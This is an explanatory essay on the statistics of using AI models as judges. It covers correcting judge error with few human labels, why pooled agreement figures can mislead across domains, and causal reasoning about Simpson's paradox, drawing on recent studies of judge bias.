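| Judge | Votes used for the correction | Raw scores: order correct | Corrected scores: order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

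GPT-4.1's raw scores already gave the right order most of the time, so a correction based on few labels mainly added noise.

A single correction applied to every model could not have changed the order. If q₀ and q₁ are the same for every model, the corrected rate increases linearly with the raw rate, so the model with the higher raw rate stays ahead. The correction only widens the gap between models, dividing it by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the human labels.

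*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which a shared correction made a wrong comparison worse. Two judges graded biology answers by the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at evaluating its answers, and their raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. A team choosing between two systems therefore needs human labels for answers from both, or good evidence that the judge makes the same errors on each.

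### Combining many judge scores with few human labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects a score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average prediction on a large unlabelled set and subtract the average error on a small labelled one. For an AI judge, this is

estimate = mean judge score on the large set − judge bias on the labelled set

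The method works for scores on a scale as well as for yes-or-no verdicts, and the interval is valid however poor the judge is. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / n + variance of the judge's scores / N)

where n is the number of human labels and N the number of answers that only the judge has scored. Judge scores are cheap, so N can be very large, and the first term then determines the margin. The estimate is more precise than the human labels alone if the judge's errors vary less than the labels do.

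A later version, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human mean on the labelled set + λ × (judge mean on the large set − judge mean on the labelled set)

If the judge gives the labelled answers higher scores than the rest, the labelled answers are probably better than average, and the formula lowers the human mean. The factor λ sets the size of this correction. It is close to zero when the judge's scores are unrelated to the human ones, so a useless judge barely changes the estimate.

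The table compares the methods for the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, assuming a true rate of 50%, 200 human labels and unlimited judge scores.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | ±8.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±5.5 points |

The sensitivity-specificity correction can make the estimate less precise than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which it does better. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%, however many judge scores there are. None of the seven judges they tested on LMArena votes, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where agreeing with people is easier.

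Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the sensitivity-specificity correction unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on LMArena votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 points wide with the sensitivity-specificity correction. But 10% of these votes is only 41 to 49 labels per pair of models. By the standard formula, those labels alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so the judges added little or no precision in this test.

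That result is consistent with a rule in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026). The paper shows that when two systems are compared and judge scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between human and judge score differences. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves only a quarter of the labels. The same algebra applies to a single rate. For the judge in the table, it gives a saving of 37.5%, so 125 labels combined with the judge's scores would give the same precision as 200 labels alone. The error rates that Chen and colleagues estimated for their judges imply savings of roughly 2% to 20%.

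The saving is still worth having, and it grows as judges improve. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate labels for each model also correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of 4.8.

### When the mix changes

All these corrections assume that the labelled answers resemble the answers the team wants to evaluate. As an example of what happens when they don't, suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 in two domains, but a specificity of 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second. People would accept half the answers in each. A team labels equal numbers of answers from both domains, gets pooled estimates of 0.7 for specificity and +0.10 for judge bias, and applies them to each domain separately.

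| Answers evaluated | True rate | Raw judge score | Sensitivity-specificity correction | Prediction-powered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First domain only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Second domain only | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Both corrections are exactly right for the mix the team fitted them on. In the second domain, the sensitivity-specificity correction gives (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.67, which removes only a sixth of the judge's error. In the first domain, the judge's two kinds of error cancelled, so the raw score was already right and both corrections make it worse.

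Less extreme changes in the mix also matter. If the second domain's share of the answers is w, the sensitivity-specificity correction gives (1 + w) / 3. Two equally good systems would appear 20 points apart if the team tested one with w = 0.8 and the other with w = 0.2.

Prediction-powered inference does better in this example, but not always. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.7 everywhere, and half of the test answers but only a quarter of the labelled answers are good. The judge then overestimates the share of good answers by 0.20 on the labelled set and 0.10 on the test set, so the prediction-powered estimate is 0.40 instead of 0.50. The sensitivity-specificity correction still gives 0.50, because the judge's error rates have not changed. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason, but acknowledge that it can fail if the type of prompt affects those error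 rates.

Fiedler's results suggest that prompt type can matter a lot. When the judge Mistral Large graded Gemma's answers, Youden's J was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology. For the other judge, Gemma 4 31B, it was 0.64 and 0.18. Because of these differences, a correction fitted on one mix of subjects is unsafe to use on another.

### Reweighting to a target mix

Supporters of a pooled figure reply that a team can state the target mix and reweight the domain results to match it, as in the Berkeley calculation. The team can get the same result by weighting each answer by its domain's target share divided by that domain's share of the sample. It must weight both the judge's scores and the labels behind the correction this way. In the example above, suppose the target is 20% from the first domain and 80% from the second. The reweighted specificity is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, the reweighted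 judge score is 0.66, and the corrected rate is (0.66 + 0.58 − 1) / 0.48 = 0.50, which is the correct value. The team can also fit a correction within each domain before averaging.

Reweighting requires the team to know the target mix. A company with an existing product can estimate it from a sample of its users' prompts, but a company that hasn't launched yet has to guess. The team also needs human labels from every domain in the target, since no weight can make up for a domain with no labels. The labelled answers within each domain also have to be representative. If the labelled coding prompts are mostly short exercises but users submit whole programs, the correction may be wrong even with the right weights.

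Reweighting also reduces precision. Suppose 20 of 200 labels are for coding answers, and coding makes up half of the target mix. Each coding label then gets a weight of 5 and every other label a weight of 0.56. If the labels vary equally in both groups, the weighted average is only as precise as an average of 72 labels drawn from the target mix. The team would do better to collect labels in roughly the target proportions from the start, though results for small domains will still be noisy.

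The statistical methods for this are still developing. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend prediction-powered inference to cases where the weights are known. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues that existing estimators offer no general solution when labelled and unlabelled data differ in their mix, and proposes solutions. Voting sites that use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next add another complication. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume that earlier votes don't affect later comparisons. The paper develops a method for cases where they do.

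### How much the mix matters on LMArena

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence here on how much a ranking depends on the mix of prompts. It analyses 135,634 LMArena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. People cast the votes, so errors by AI judges don't affect the results. The team used language models to sort the prompts into 400 narrow topics and 53 broader categories, and refined the categories by hand.

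About 30% of the prompts from LMArena's users concerned programming and software development. More than 1,000 were greetings such as "hi there", and users still picked a winner 79% of the time. Another 205 asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". A pooled ranking counts all these votes equally. It may describe the preferences of LMArena's users well, but few companies have customers who send the same prompts.

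Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate in each category and compared each ranking with the overall one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the models were in the same order in both rankings.

| Category | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering; home maintenance; servers and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web frontend | 0.70 |
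| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

The overall ranking would serve well enough for many purposes. But a company that used it alone to choose a model for data processing would have missed some of the best candidates, because three of the eight Claude models were in the top five for that work and none was in the overall top 20. Similarly, minimax-m1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30.

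Some of the variation between categories must be noise, because the smaller ones have few votes per model. Jung and colleagues smoothed the win rates to reduce this noise. Chance can't plausibly explain the minimax-m1 result, which was more than eight standard errors from the model's win rate in other categories.

The overall ranking may not suit a domain even if that domain supplies a large share of the prompts. Programming is the largest subject on the site, yet the ranking for web frontend work, a part of programming, was among the least similar to the overall one.

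The team built a tool that recalculates the ranking for categories and weights chosen by the user, and tried it with ten practitioners. One said the recalculated rankings could help a team explain its choice of model. The same person disregarded a 100% win rate because it came from too few votes. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. A developer can also look for the weights that put its own model first, which brings back the problem of favourable slices. Taking the weights from usage records and fixing them before anyone sees the scores would prevent that.

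## The case for a separate figure for each domain

A user usually uses an AI judge in one domain at a time. The chatbot in the earlier example answers 71% of prompts acceptably, but someone who asks it only for mathematics gets an acceptable answer half the time. Similarly, a team that compares coding models depends on the judge's accuracy on code, and a team that trains a coding model on the judge's scores also trains it on the judge's mistakes on code.

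A good pooled figure guarantees very little about a small domain. If a judge agrees with people on a share A of all items, and a domain supplies a share w of the items, the lowest possible agreement in that domain is

1 − (1 − A) / w

or zero if the result is negative. This is the case in which all the judge's errors fall in the one domain. With 85% agreement overall, a domain that supplies half of the items must have at least 70%. A domain that supplies 15% or less could have none at all. In a less extreme case, a judge that tosses a coin in a tenth of the items and agrees with people on 89% of the rest still reaches 85% overall.

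PRIMEAPE reports that LLaMA-3.3-70B's verdicts matched human verdicts 58% of the time when averaged over seven languages and five criteria, but only 6% of the time on safety in Yoruba. The model almost always picked a winner there when people saw a tie. Only two of the twelve judges did better on safety in Yoruba than a program that always gives the most common human answer.

### Judges that change places

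In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) compared two judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both small models that run on an ordinary computer. GPT-2, an old and very small model, answered 100 questions three times each with different sampling settings. Nine people scored the 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each judge scored them three times with the same rubric. The table compares the judges' average scores with the human averages.

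| Category (60 answers each) | LLaMA: correlation | Qwen: correlation | LLaMA: average error | Qwen: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 0.678 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| Instruction following | 0.462 | 0.154 | 24.6 | 16.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 | 36.0 | 17.3 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 0.130 | 25.5 | 18.3 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 0.132 | 26.6 | 21.7 |
| All answers | 0.275 | 0.340 | 27.7 | 18.6 |

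Qwen has the higher correlation overall, but LLaMA would be the better choice for ranking answers by how well they follow instructions. The pooled figures also describe neither judge well. LLaMA is fairly good on factual questions and close to useless on mathematics, while Qwen is good on both and poor on the other three categories. LLaMA's small lead on writing could easily be due to chance with 60 answers.

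The ranking of the judges also depends on the measure. Qwen's average error is smaller in every category, including instruction following. Much of LLaMA's error comes from scoring answers too high, by 23 points on average, compared with 10 for Qwen. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the order of the answers.

Grouping the same data in other ways also changes the ranking. When Tiwari grouped the answers by sampling temperature, which controls how random GPT-2's output is, Qwen had the higher correlation at the low and medium settings and LLaMA at the high one (0.264 to 0.184). A separate figure for each domain doesn't settle which judge is better within that domain, because the answers in a domain can also be divided into groups.

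Both judges are weak by current standards, but the rankings of much stronger judges also change between benchmarks. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. JudgeBench has 350 items in mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B falls from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to fifth.

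Kappas are more informative here than ranks, which overstate some of this movement because all 21 judges have similar kappas on MT-Bench. Llama leads MiniMax by only 0.035 on MT-Bench but trails it by 0.432 on JudgeBench. Pooling the items from all three benchmarks would hide most of the gap between Llama and Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench, which would supply just 6% of the items. Their raw agreement rates would be about 86% and 90%, compared with 66% and 96% on JudgeBench alone.

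The benchmarks differ in more than subject, however. JudgeBench's labels record which answer is correct, while MT-Bench's record which one people preferred, so a judge could do well on one and badly on the other even if both covered the same subjects. Norman and colleagues also switched off the built-in reasoning of seven judges, which may have hurt their performance most on difficult problems. That can't explain Llama's fall, because Llama wasn't one of the seven.

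Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are in the top four on all three benchmarks, so a team that can afford either would lose little by choosing on a pooled figure. Separate figures matter more when choosing among cheaper models. Swapping the order of the answers changed Llama's verdict on 8% of MT-Bench items and 25% of JudgeBench items. For Gemini and Claude, that rate was about 40% lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

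Raw agreement is a poor basis for comparison across benchmarks. It exceeds kappa by an average of 39 percentage points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Llama has 84% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.47 on MT-Bench, compared with 89% and 0.77 on RewardBench. The treatment of ties probably explains part of the MT-Bench gap. Even within MT-Bench, a judge's rank can differ between the two measures. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks sixth by raw agreement and 13th by kappa.

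PRIMEAPE shows a similar pattern in much smaller subsets of the data. Mikhailov and colleagues rank judges by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie). Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first overall and in six of the seven languages, while Qwen3-32B ranks first in Urdu. But when the team divides the data by both language and criterion, Gemini leads in only 12 of the 35 combinations. Eight other judges lead in the rest, including two small models that rank tenth and eleventh of twelve overall.

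Those 35 winners are much less reliable than the overall winner. The same judge came first under all three tested wordings of the judging prompt in only 4 of the 35 combinations. The human labels also vary for reasons unrelated to the judges. On naturalness, raters called 2.5% of the Hindi comparisons a tie and 95.1% of the French ones. A difference this large probably reflects how the raters used the tie option as well as the answers they compared. Every judge tested did worse on French naturalness than a program that always gives the most common label.

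### Agreement that looks better in the pool

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement between human and model scores for the pooled data than for most of the individual benchmarks. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores and, unlike ordinary correlation, falls if one set of scores is consistently higher than the other. The table gives the results on the 0 to 5 scale, comparing each item's average human score with its average model score.

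| Benchmark | What the raters assessed | Agreement | Average error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 10.2% |
| MoralChoice | Moral decisions | 0.891 | 9.5% |
| ToxiGen | Toxic language | 0.862 | 13.0% |
| SummEval | Summaries | 0.582 | 10.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.565 | 15.7% |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended answers | 0.517 | 8.5% |
| All items | | 0.853 | 11.1% |

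The pooled agreement is 0.853, well above the plain average of 0.72 across the six benchmarks. A developer who relied on the pooled figure for summaries or open-ended answers, two of the most common uses of AI judges, would badly overestimate how well the models track human scores on those tasks.

The pooled error doesn't have this problem, because it is the average of the six errors. But judged by error alone, the models would seem to do best on MT-Bench, where agreement is lowest. This is probably because people gave most of the MT-Bench answers similar scores, so the models can come close to every score and still fail to tell the better answers from the worse ones.

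The intraclass correlation depends heavily on how much the scores vary, so benchmarks with widely spread scores dominate the pooled value. Li and colleagues call the result a "reliability illusion". Differences between the benchmarks' average scores could raise the pooled figure further. The same mechanism gave a judge with no skill a kappa of 0.64 in the earlier example.

Pooling also hid disagreement among the models. Across all items, the reliability of the average score was 0.944 for the six models and 0.957 for the twelve people. On summaries alone, it was 0.573 for the models and 0.930 for the people. Averaging more raters raises reliability, but this explains only part of the gap, since the standard formula for panel size predicts about 0.73 for twelve such models.

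Even the best scale depends on the benchmark. On the pooled data, agreement is highest with the 0 to 5 scale and lowest with the 0 to 10 scale. On MT-Bench, agreement is highest with the 0 to 10 scale (0.570, against 0.517 for 0 to 5), though this difference is small for 25 items.

### Biases that offset each other

*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), which tests AI-written reports on racial bias in Californian sentencing, shows a mild case of masking. GPT-5-mini both wrote and graded the reports. Its scores were 0.05 lower than those of human evaluators overall, but 0.05 higher for explaining p-values and 0.19 lower for describing the limits of the data (0.75 against 0.94). A lawyer who relied on the overall figure would expect the model's grades to be nearly unbiased, and might then spend time revising sections on data limitations that the human evaluators thought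 were good.

Pooling can also hide the effect of a change in the prompt. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven judges changed their verdicts when an edit changed the quality being judged. Pressure for accuracy raised the judges' sensitivity to one kind of change and lowered it to another, which a pooled measure of sensitivity hides. The paper also gives a reason for caution about high agreement in general, because predictors that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

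Self-preference can be positive or negative, depending on the judge. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 prompts. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers, and two answers counted as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answer against equally good ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders. Self-preference was measured as how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

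The scores ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which marked down its own answers. Seventeen of the 20 differed significantly from zero. But their plain average is +0.02, so anyone who pooled the models would conclude that AI judges have almost no self-preference.

Two tables in the paper conflict, which weakens its evidence on task types. For Gemma-3-27B on text generation, one gives −0.12 and the other +0.117. For a reasoning version of Qwen3, the scores on the three main task types range from +0.47 to +0.86 in one table and from +0.34 to +0.54 in the other. Its pooled score is +0.124, but those task types supply 86 of the 100 prompts and the pooled score should be close to a weighted average of the task-type scores, so these figures are very unlikely to all be correct.

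Grok-4-Fast is a safer example because the tables show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues classify it as an objective judge, with a pooled score of +0.035 that isn't significant. On text generation, it favoured its own answers by 0.10 or 0.17, depending on the table, both above the paper's threshold of 0.08 for a biased judge. Its scores on the other two main task types were close to zero. Since two AI judges decided which answers were equally good, real differences in quality may account for some of these scores. In a check on 1,000 answers, three human experts agreed with the AI judges about whether the two answers were equally good in 79.8% of the pairs.

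Length bias in PRIMEAPE varies by criterion as well as by language. Mikhailov and colleagues found that the judges' and the raters' preferences for longer answers differed by 6.5 percentage points for naturalness and 1.4 for relevance. Length bias therefore matters more to a team comparing answers for naturalness than to one comparing them for relevance.

Pooling can also hide a split in the human labels while leaving the judge's bias clear. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares short stories by reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before answering) with stories by similar models without that training. Seven students read 60 pairs of stories. A panel of AI judges scored each story separately, and the story with the higher score counted as the panel's preference.

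| Comparison | Pairs | Students prefer the reasoning model | AI judge prefers the reasoning model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic reasoning, and GPT-4o | 20 | 60.0% | 100% | +40 points |
| GPT-5, high reasoning, and GPT-4o | 20 | 62.9% | 100% | +37 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 42.9% | 95% | +52 points |
| All pairs | 60 | 55.2% | 98.3% | +43 points |

The judge chose the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students chose it 55.2% of the time. The judge is biased in the same direction in all three comparisons, so pooling doesn't hide its bias, and the pooled difference of 43 points is a reasonable indication of it. The students' pooled figure is less informative because they leaned towards GPT-5 but away from DeepSeek-R1. The judge and the students agreed 64.9% of the time on average, but only 30.0% of the time on the overall preference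 between the DeepSeek stories, which is below chance.

The split between the model families could still be due to chance. The 95% intervals for all three human preference rates include 50%, and pairs of students agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. The judge's strong preference is much harder to attribute to chance. All five configurations in the panel favoured the reasoning models, even though the researchers had tuned the panel to match human ratings of an earlier collection of stories.

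A fairness study outside AI judging shows masking especially clearly. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models to avoid gender stereotypes and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about nine attributes such as age, religion and physical appearance. Half of the questions give too little information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown" or similar, while the other half give enough to identify the right person.

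Across all the questions, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, by an average of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On the ambiguous questions alone, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, and Llama also got worse on sexual orientation and disability. Larger gains on the clear questions hid these losses, which may have occurred because training made the models more likely to name a person instead of answering "unknown". Part of Mistral's gain came from giving its answers in the required format more often.

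Paraschou and colleagues link this result to Simpson's paradox, but accuracy fell on one half of the questions and rose on the other, so the reversal isn't complete.

### Is there a published complete reversal?

No published comparison of AI judges with human raters appears to show a complete reversal. The table sorts the published cases by how the pooled result differs from the results for individual slices.

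| Kind of divergence | Case | Pooled result | Results in slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed ranking | Two small judges, by category | Qwen ahead of LLaMA | LLaMA ahead on instruction following |
| Changed ranking | 21 judges, by benchmark | None reported | Llama 3.3 70B fifth on one benchmark, 20th on another |
| Changed ranking | PRIMEAPE, by language and criterion | Gemini 2.5 Pro first | First in 12 of 35 combinations |
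| Inflation | Grading scales, by benchmark | Agreement of 0.853 | 0.52 to 0.58 on three of six benchmarks |
| Masking | Self-preference, by judge | Average of +0.02 | −0.23 to +0.31 |
| Masking | Court reports, by criterion | Judge 0.05 too harsh | 0.05 too generous to 0.19 too harsh |
| Masking | Fairness training, by context | Accuracy on physical appearance up | Down on ambiguous questions, up on clear ones |
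| Dilution | Grok-4-Fast's self-preference, by task | +0.035 | +0.10 or +0.17 on text generation, near zero elsewhere |
| Difference in size | PRIMEAPE length bias, by language | +4.7 points | +7.5 to +8.9 in four languages, about zero in Hindi and Yoruba |
| Split in human labels only | Short stories, by model family | Students 55% for reasoning models | 60% and 63% for GPT-5, 43% for DeepSeek-R1 |

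The absence is less surprising because many studies have every judge score the same items, which rules out a complete reversal in raw agreement or average error. In Tiwari's table, for example, a complete reversal was possible in the correlations but not in the average errors.

The closest thing to a reversal comes from software engineering. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses AI and human ratings of 1,163 code summaries, 400 commit messages (descriptions of code changes) and 124 pieces of code rated by people for readability. Researchers usually measure how well the judge agrees with the median human rating, then compare that with how well individual people agree with each other. This favours the judge, because a median is less noisy than one person's rating. The paper instead compares each person with the median of the other raters.

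On this fairer comparison, the best judge from each original study did worse than people overall. But some judges seemed to do better than people on contested items, where the raters disagreed. Such items are common in some of the data. When six raters scored how well commit messages explained the reason for a change, they all gave the same score to only 21% of messages, and nearly half of the messages fell into the group with the most disagreement.

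Most of this apparent advantage probably comes from how the slices were chosen. Suppose two people give yes-or-no verdicts, and a researcher selects the items on which they disagree. Their agreement on those items is zero by definition. Any third verdict must match one of the two, so a third rater agrees with them half the time on average, even by tossing a coin. The selection lowers the people's measured agreement without doing the same to the judge's.

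He and colleagues checked for this by putting a person in the judge's place. On contested code summaries, the human stand-in showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo when rating how well a summary covers the content. For commit messages, the fairer baseline alone reduced GPT-4's advantage. Separate figures can therefore also mislead if researchers use the same human ratings to choose the slices and to measure agreement within them. Each commit message had six raters, so the team could avoid this by using three to sort the messages and the other three to measure agreement.

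## The case for letting causes decide what to separate

For the same table of numbers, either the pooled figure or the separate ones may be right, depending on how the data arose. Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed this in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1981) with an invented example of 80 patients.

| | Men who recovered | Women who recovered | All who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
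| Treated | 18 of 30 (60%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Untreated | 7 of 10 (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

With treatment, the recovery rate is 10 points lower in each sex but 10 points higher overall. A doctor should rely on the figures for each sex and withhold the treatment. The treatment looks good in the pooled data only because most of the treated patients were men, who recover more often with or without it.

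Lindley and Novick then applied the same numbers to a farming example. The treated patients become plants of a white variety, the untreated ones plants of a black variety, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. Here the farmer should use the pooled figures and plant the white variety. It yields more partly because it grows taller, and the farmer can't choose a plant's height separately from its variety.

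Lindley and Novick explained the difference without mentioning causes, by asking which recorded cases a new case resembles. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference, argued in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2014) that causes distinguish the two stories. A patient's sex influenced who got the treatment, whereas a plant's variety influenced its height. Pearl's rule, the back-door criterion, is to separate the data by factors that block every path to the outcome that starts with an arrow into the cause, and never by anything the cause affects. No statistical test of the numbers in the table could replace this rule, because they are identical in both stories.

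### Three diagrams for an AI judge

The same 80 cases can describe a judge if the rows are long and short answers and the percentages are the share of answers the judge accepts. Suppose, for simplicity, that people accept half the answers in every cell. Any difference in the judge's acceptance rates is then a difference in its bias.

**Domain as a confounder.** Let the columns be chat and coding. Chat prompts invite long answers, and the judge is more lenient on chat:

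length ← domain → verdict, and length → verdict

Domain influences both length and verdict, so it creates an association between them that has nothing to do with the effect of length. The analyst should split by domain and then average the results with the same weights for long and short answers:

acceptance rate if all answers were long = Σ (domain's share × acceptance rate of long answers in that domain)

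This gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% for long answers and 50% for short ones, so the judge penalises length by 10 points. The earlier invented example, in which pooling turned a 10-point benefit of length into a 14-point penalty, had the same diagram.

**A slice on the path from length to verdict.** Now let the columns be answers with and without a worked example. Long answers have more room for one, and the judge likes worked examples:

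length → worked example → verdict, and length → verdict

A factor on the path between cause and effect is a mediator. If a team trains its model to write longer answers, many of them will gain a worked example, and the judge will accept 10 points more of them, though people would not. The pooled figure therefore correctly measures what the team would gain from this judge by writing longer answers. Splitting the answers by whether they contain an example would remove the route through worked examples and give a 10-point penalty. That penalty is only the effect of length when the presence of an example is fixed, and it is correct only if nothing else, such as the care that went into the answer, influences both examples and verdicts.

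**A slice defined by an outcome.** Take 400 new answers, 100 of each combination of long or short and sound or flawed. The judge accepts 80% of sound answers and 20% of flawed ones, whatever their length, so it accepts 50% of long answers and 50% of short ones. Suppose human raters disagree about half of the answers that are long, flawed or both, but about only a tenth of the short, sound ones, which are easy to check:

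length → rater disagreement ← flaws → verdict

The contested answers are then 50 long sound ones, 50 long flawed ones, 10 short sound ones and 50 short flawed ones. The judge accepts 50% of the long answers but only (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50) / 60 = 30% of the short ones, so it appears to reward length by 20 points. On the uncontested answers it appears to penalise length by 9 points. Both effects are false, and they arise because selecting contested answers links length to quality. A short answer that raters disagree about is usually flawed, while a long one may be contested only because it is long.

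Comparing the judge with the correct labels reverses the direction of the error but doesn't remove it. The judge is 20 points too harsh on sound answers and 20 points too generous on flawed ones, so on the contested slice it would seem to be 13 points harsher on long answers than on short ones. Slices by rater consensus have other uses, but they can't isolate the effect of length.

The order of events helps with sorting factors into these diagrams. A prompt's domain exists before anyone answers it, so the length of an answer cannot affect it, provided the analyst assigns domains from the prompt alone. If a language model reads the prompt and the answer together, it may classify a long answer with code in it as coding and a short answer to the same prompt as chat, so the domain depends partly on the answer. Timing isn't a complete guide. Pearl gives diagrams in which the cause does not affect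 a factor, but the analyst still should not split by it, because the factor reflects two hidden influences and splitting would create an association between them.

### Why more slices are not always safer

Analysts who distrust a pooled result can nearly always find a split that contradicts it if they can choose how to divide the cases. Percus and Percus (2008) describe this in *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How to win without overtly cheating)*. Whether an ordinary Simpson reversal occurs, by contrast, depends on the data.

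Suppose a judge accepts 60 of 100 long answers and 50 of 100 short ones. The following division reverses the result in both parts.

| | Long answers accepted | Short answers accepted | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 56 of 70 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | −10 |
| Part 2 | 4 of 30 (13%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | −10 |
| All | 60 of 100 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | +10 |

This split works by putting most of the accepted answers in part 1, along with many of the rejected long ones. An analyst could also erase the gap by putting two thirds of the long answers and half of the short ones into a part where the judge accepts 80% of each, and the rest into a part where it accepts 20% of each. Length then makes no difference within either part, though the judge still accepts 60% of long answers and 50% of short ones overall.

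Percus and Percus note that such a division may not be statistically convincing. With 100 answers of each kind, none of the differences in the table is significant. With 1,000 of each in the same proportions, all of them would be, so a large evaluation protects against such divisions less than one might expect. An analyst who has the verdicts can construct the parts first and then look for a plausible description of them.

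Some divisions of this kind are legitimate. In a hospital example that Percus and Percus adapted, 90% of hospital A's patients recover and 80% of hospital B's. Yet B has the higher recovery rate both among patients who arrive in good condition (98.3% to A's 96.7%) and among those who arrive in poor condition (52.5% to 30%). Patients' condition comes before their treatment and affects their recovery, so a patient who trusts this division should prefer B. But good and poor condition have no sharp boundary, and someone who wanted B to look better could have chosen the dividing line for that purpose and produced much the same numbers. The split is trustworthy only if the hospitals classed each patient on arrival, by a rule that did not depend on who recovered.

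Pooling is open to the same abuse. Percus and Percus mention a drug manufacturer whose product failed to beat a placebo in two trials. The manufacturer then proposed combining the trials because the drug did better in the combined data, but the regulator's panel refused.

Odds ratios can change when the data are split by domain, even if domain has no association with length and so is not a confounder. A team that adds domain to a logistic regression and sees the length coefficient rise might conclude that it has removed a confounder, when it has only changed what the coefficient measures. Differences in acceptance rates are a better check, because their average across domains equals the pooled difference when the domain mix is the same at every length.

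### Self-preference after quality is held fixed

Judges' preference for their own answers is a hard case for the causal approach, because authorship affects the verdict in several ways. A strong model writes better answers, which a fair judge should reward. When it acts as the judge, it may also favour its own answers because the text is familiar or because it recognises its own style. Measuring this favouritism requires holding quality fixed, even though quality is a mediator. Familiarity and recognition should not be held fixed, because they are how the favouritism works.

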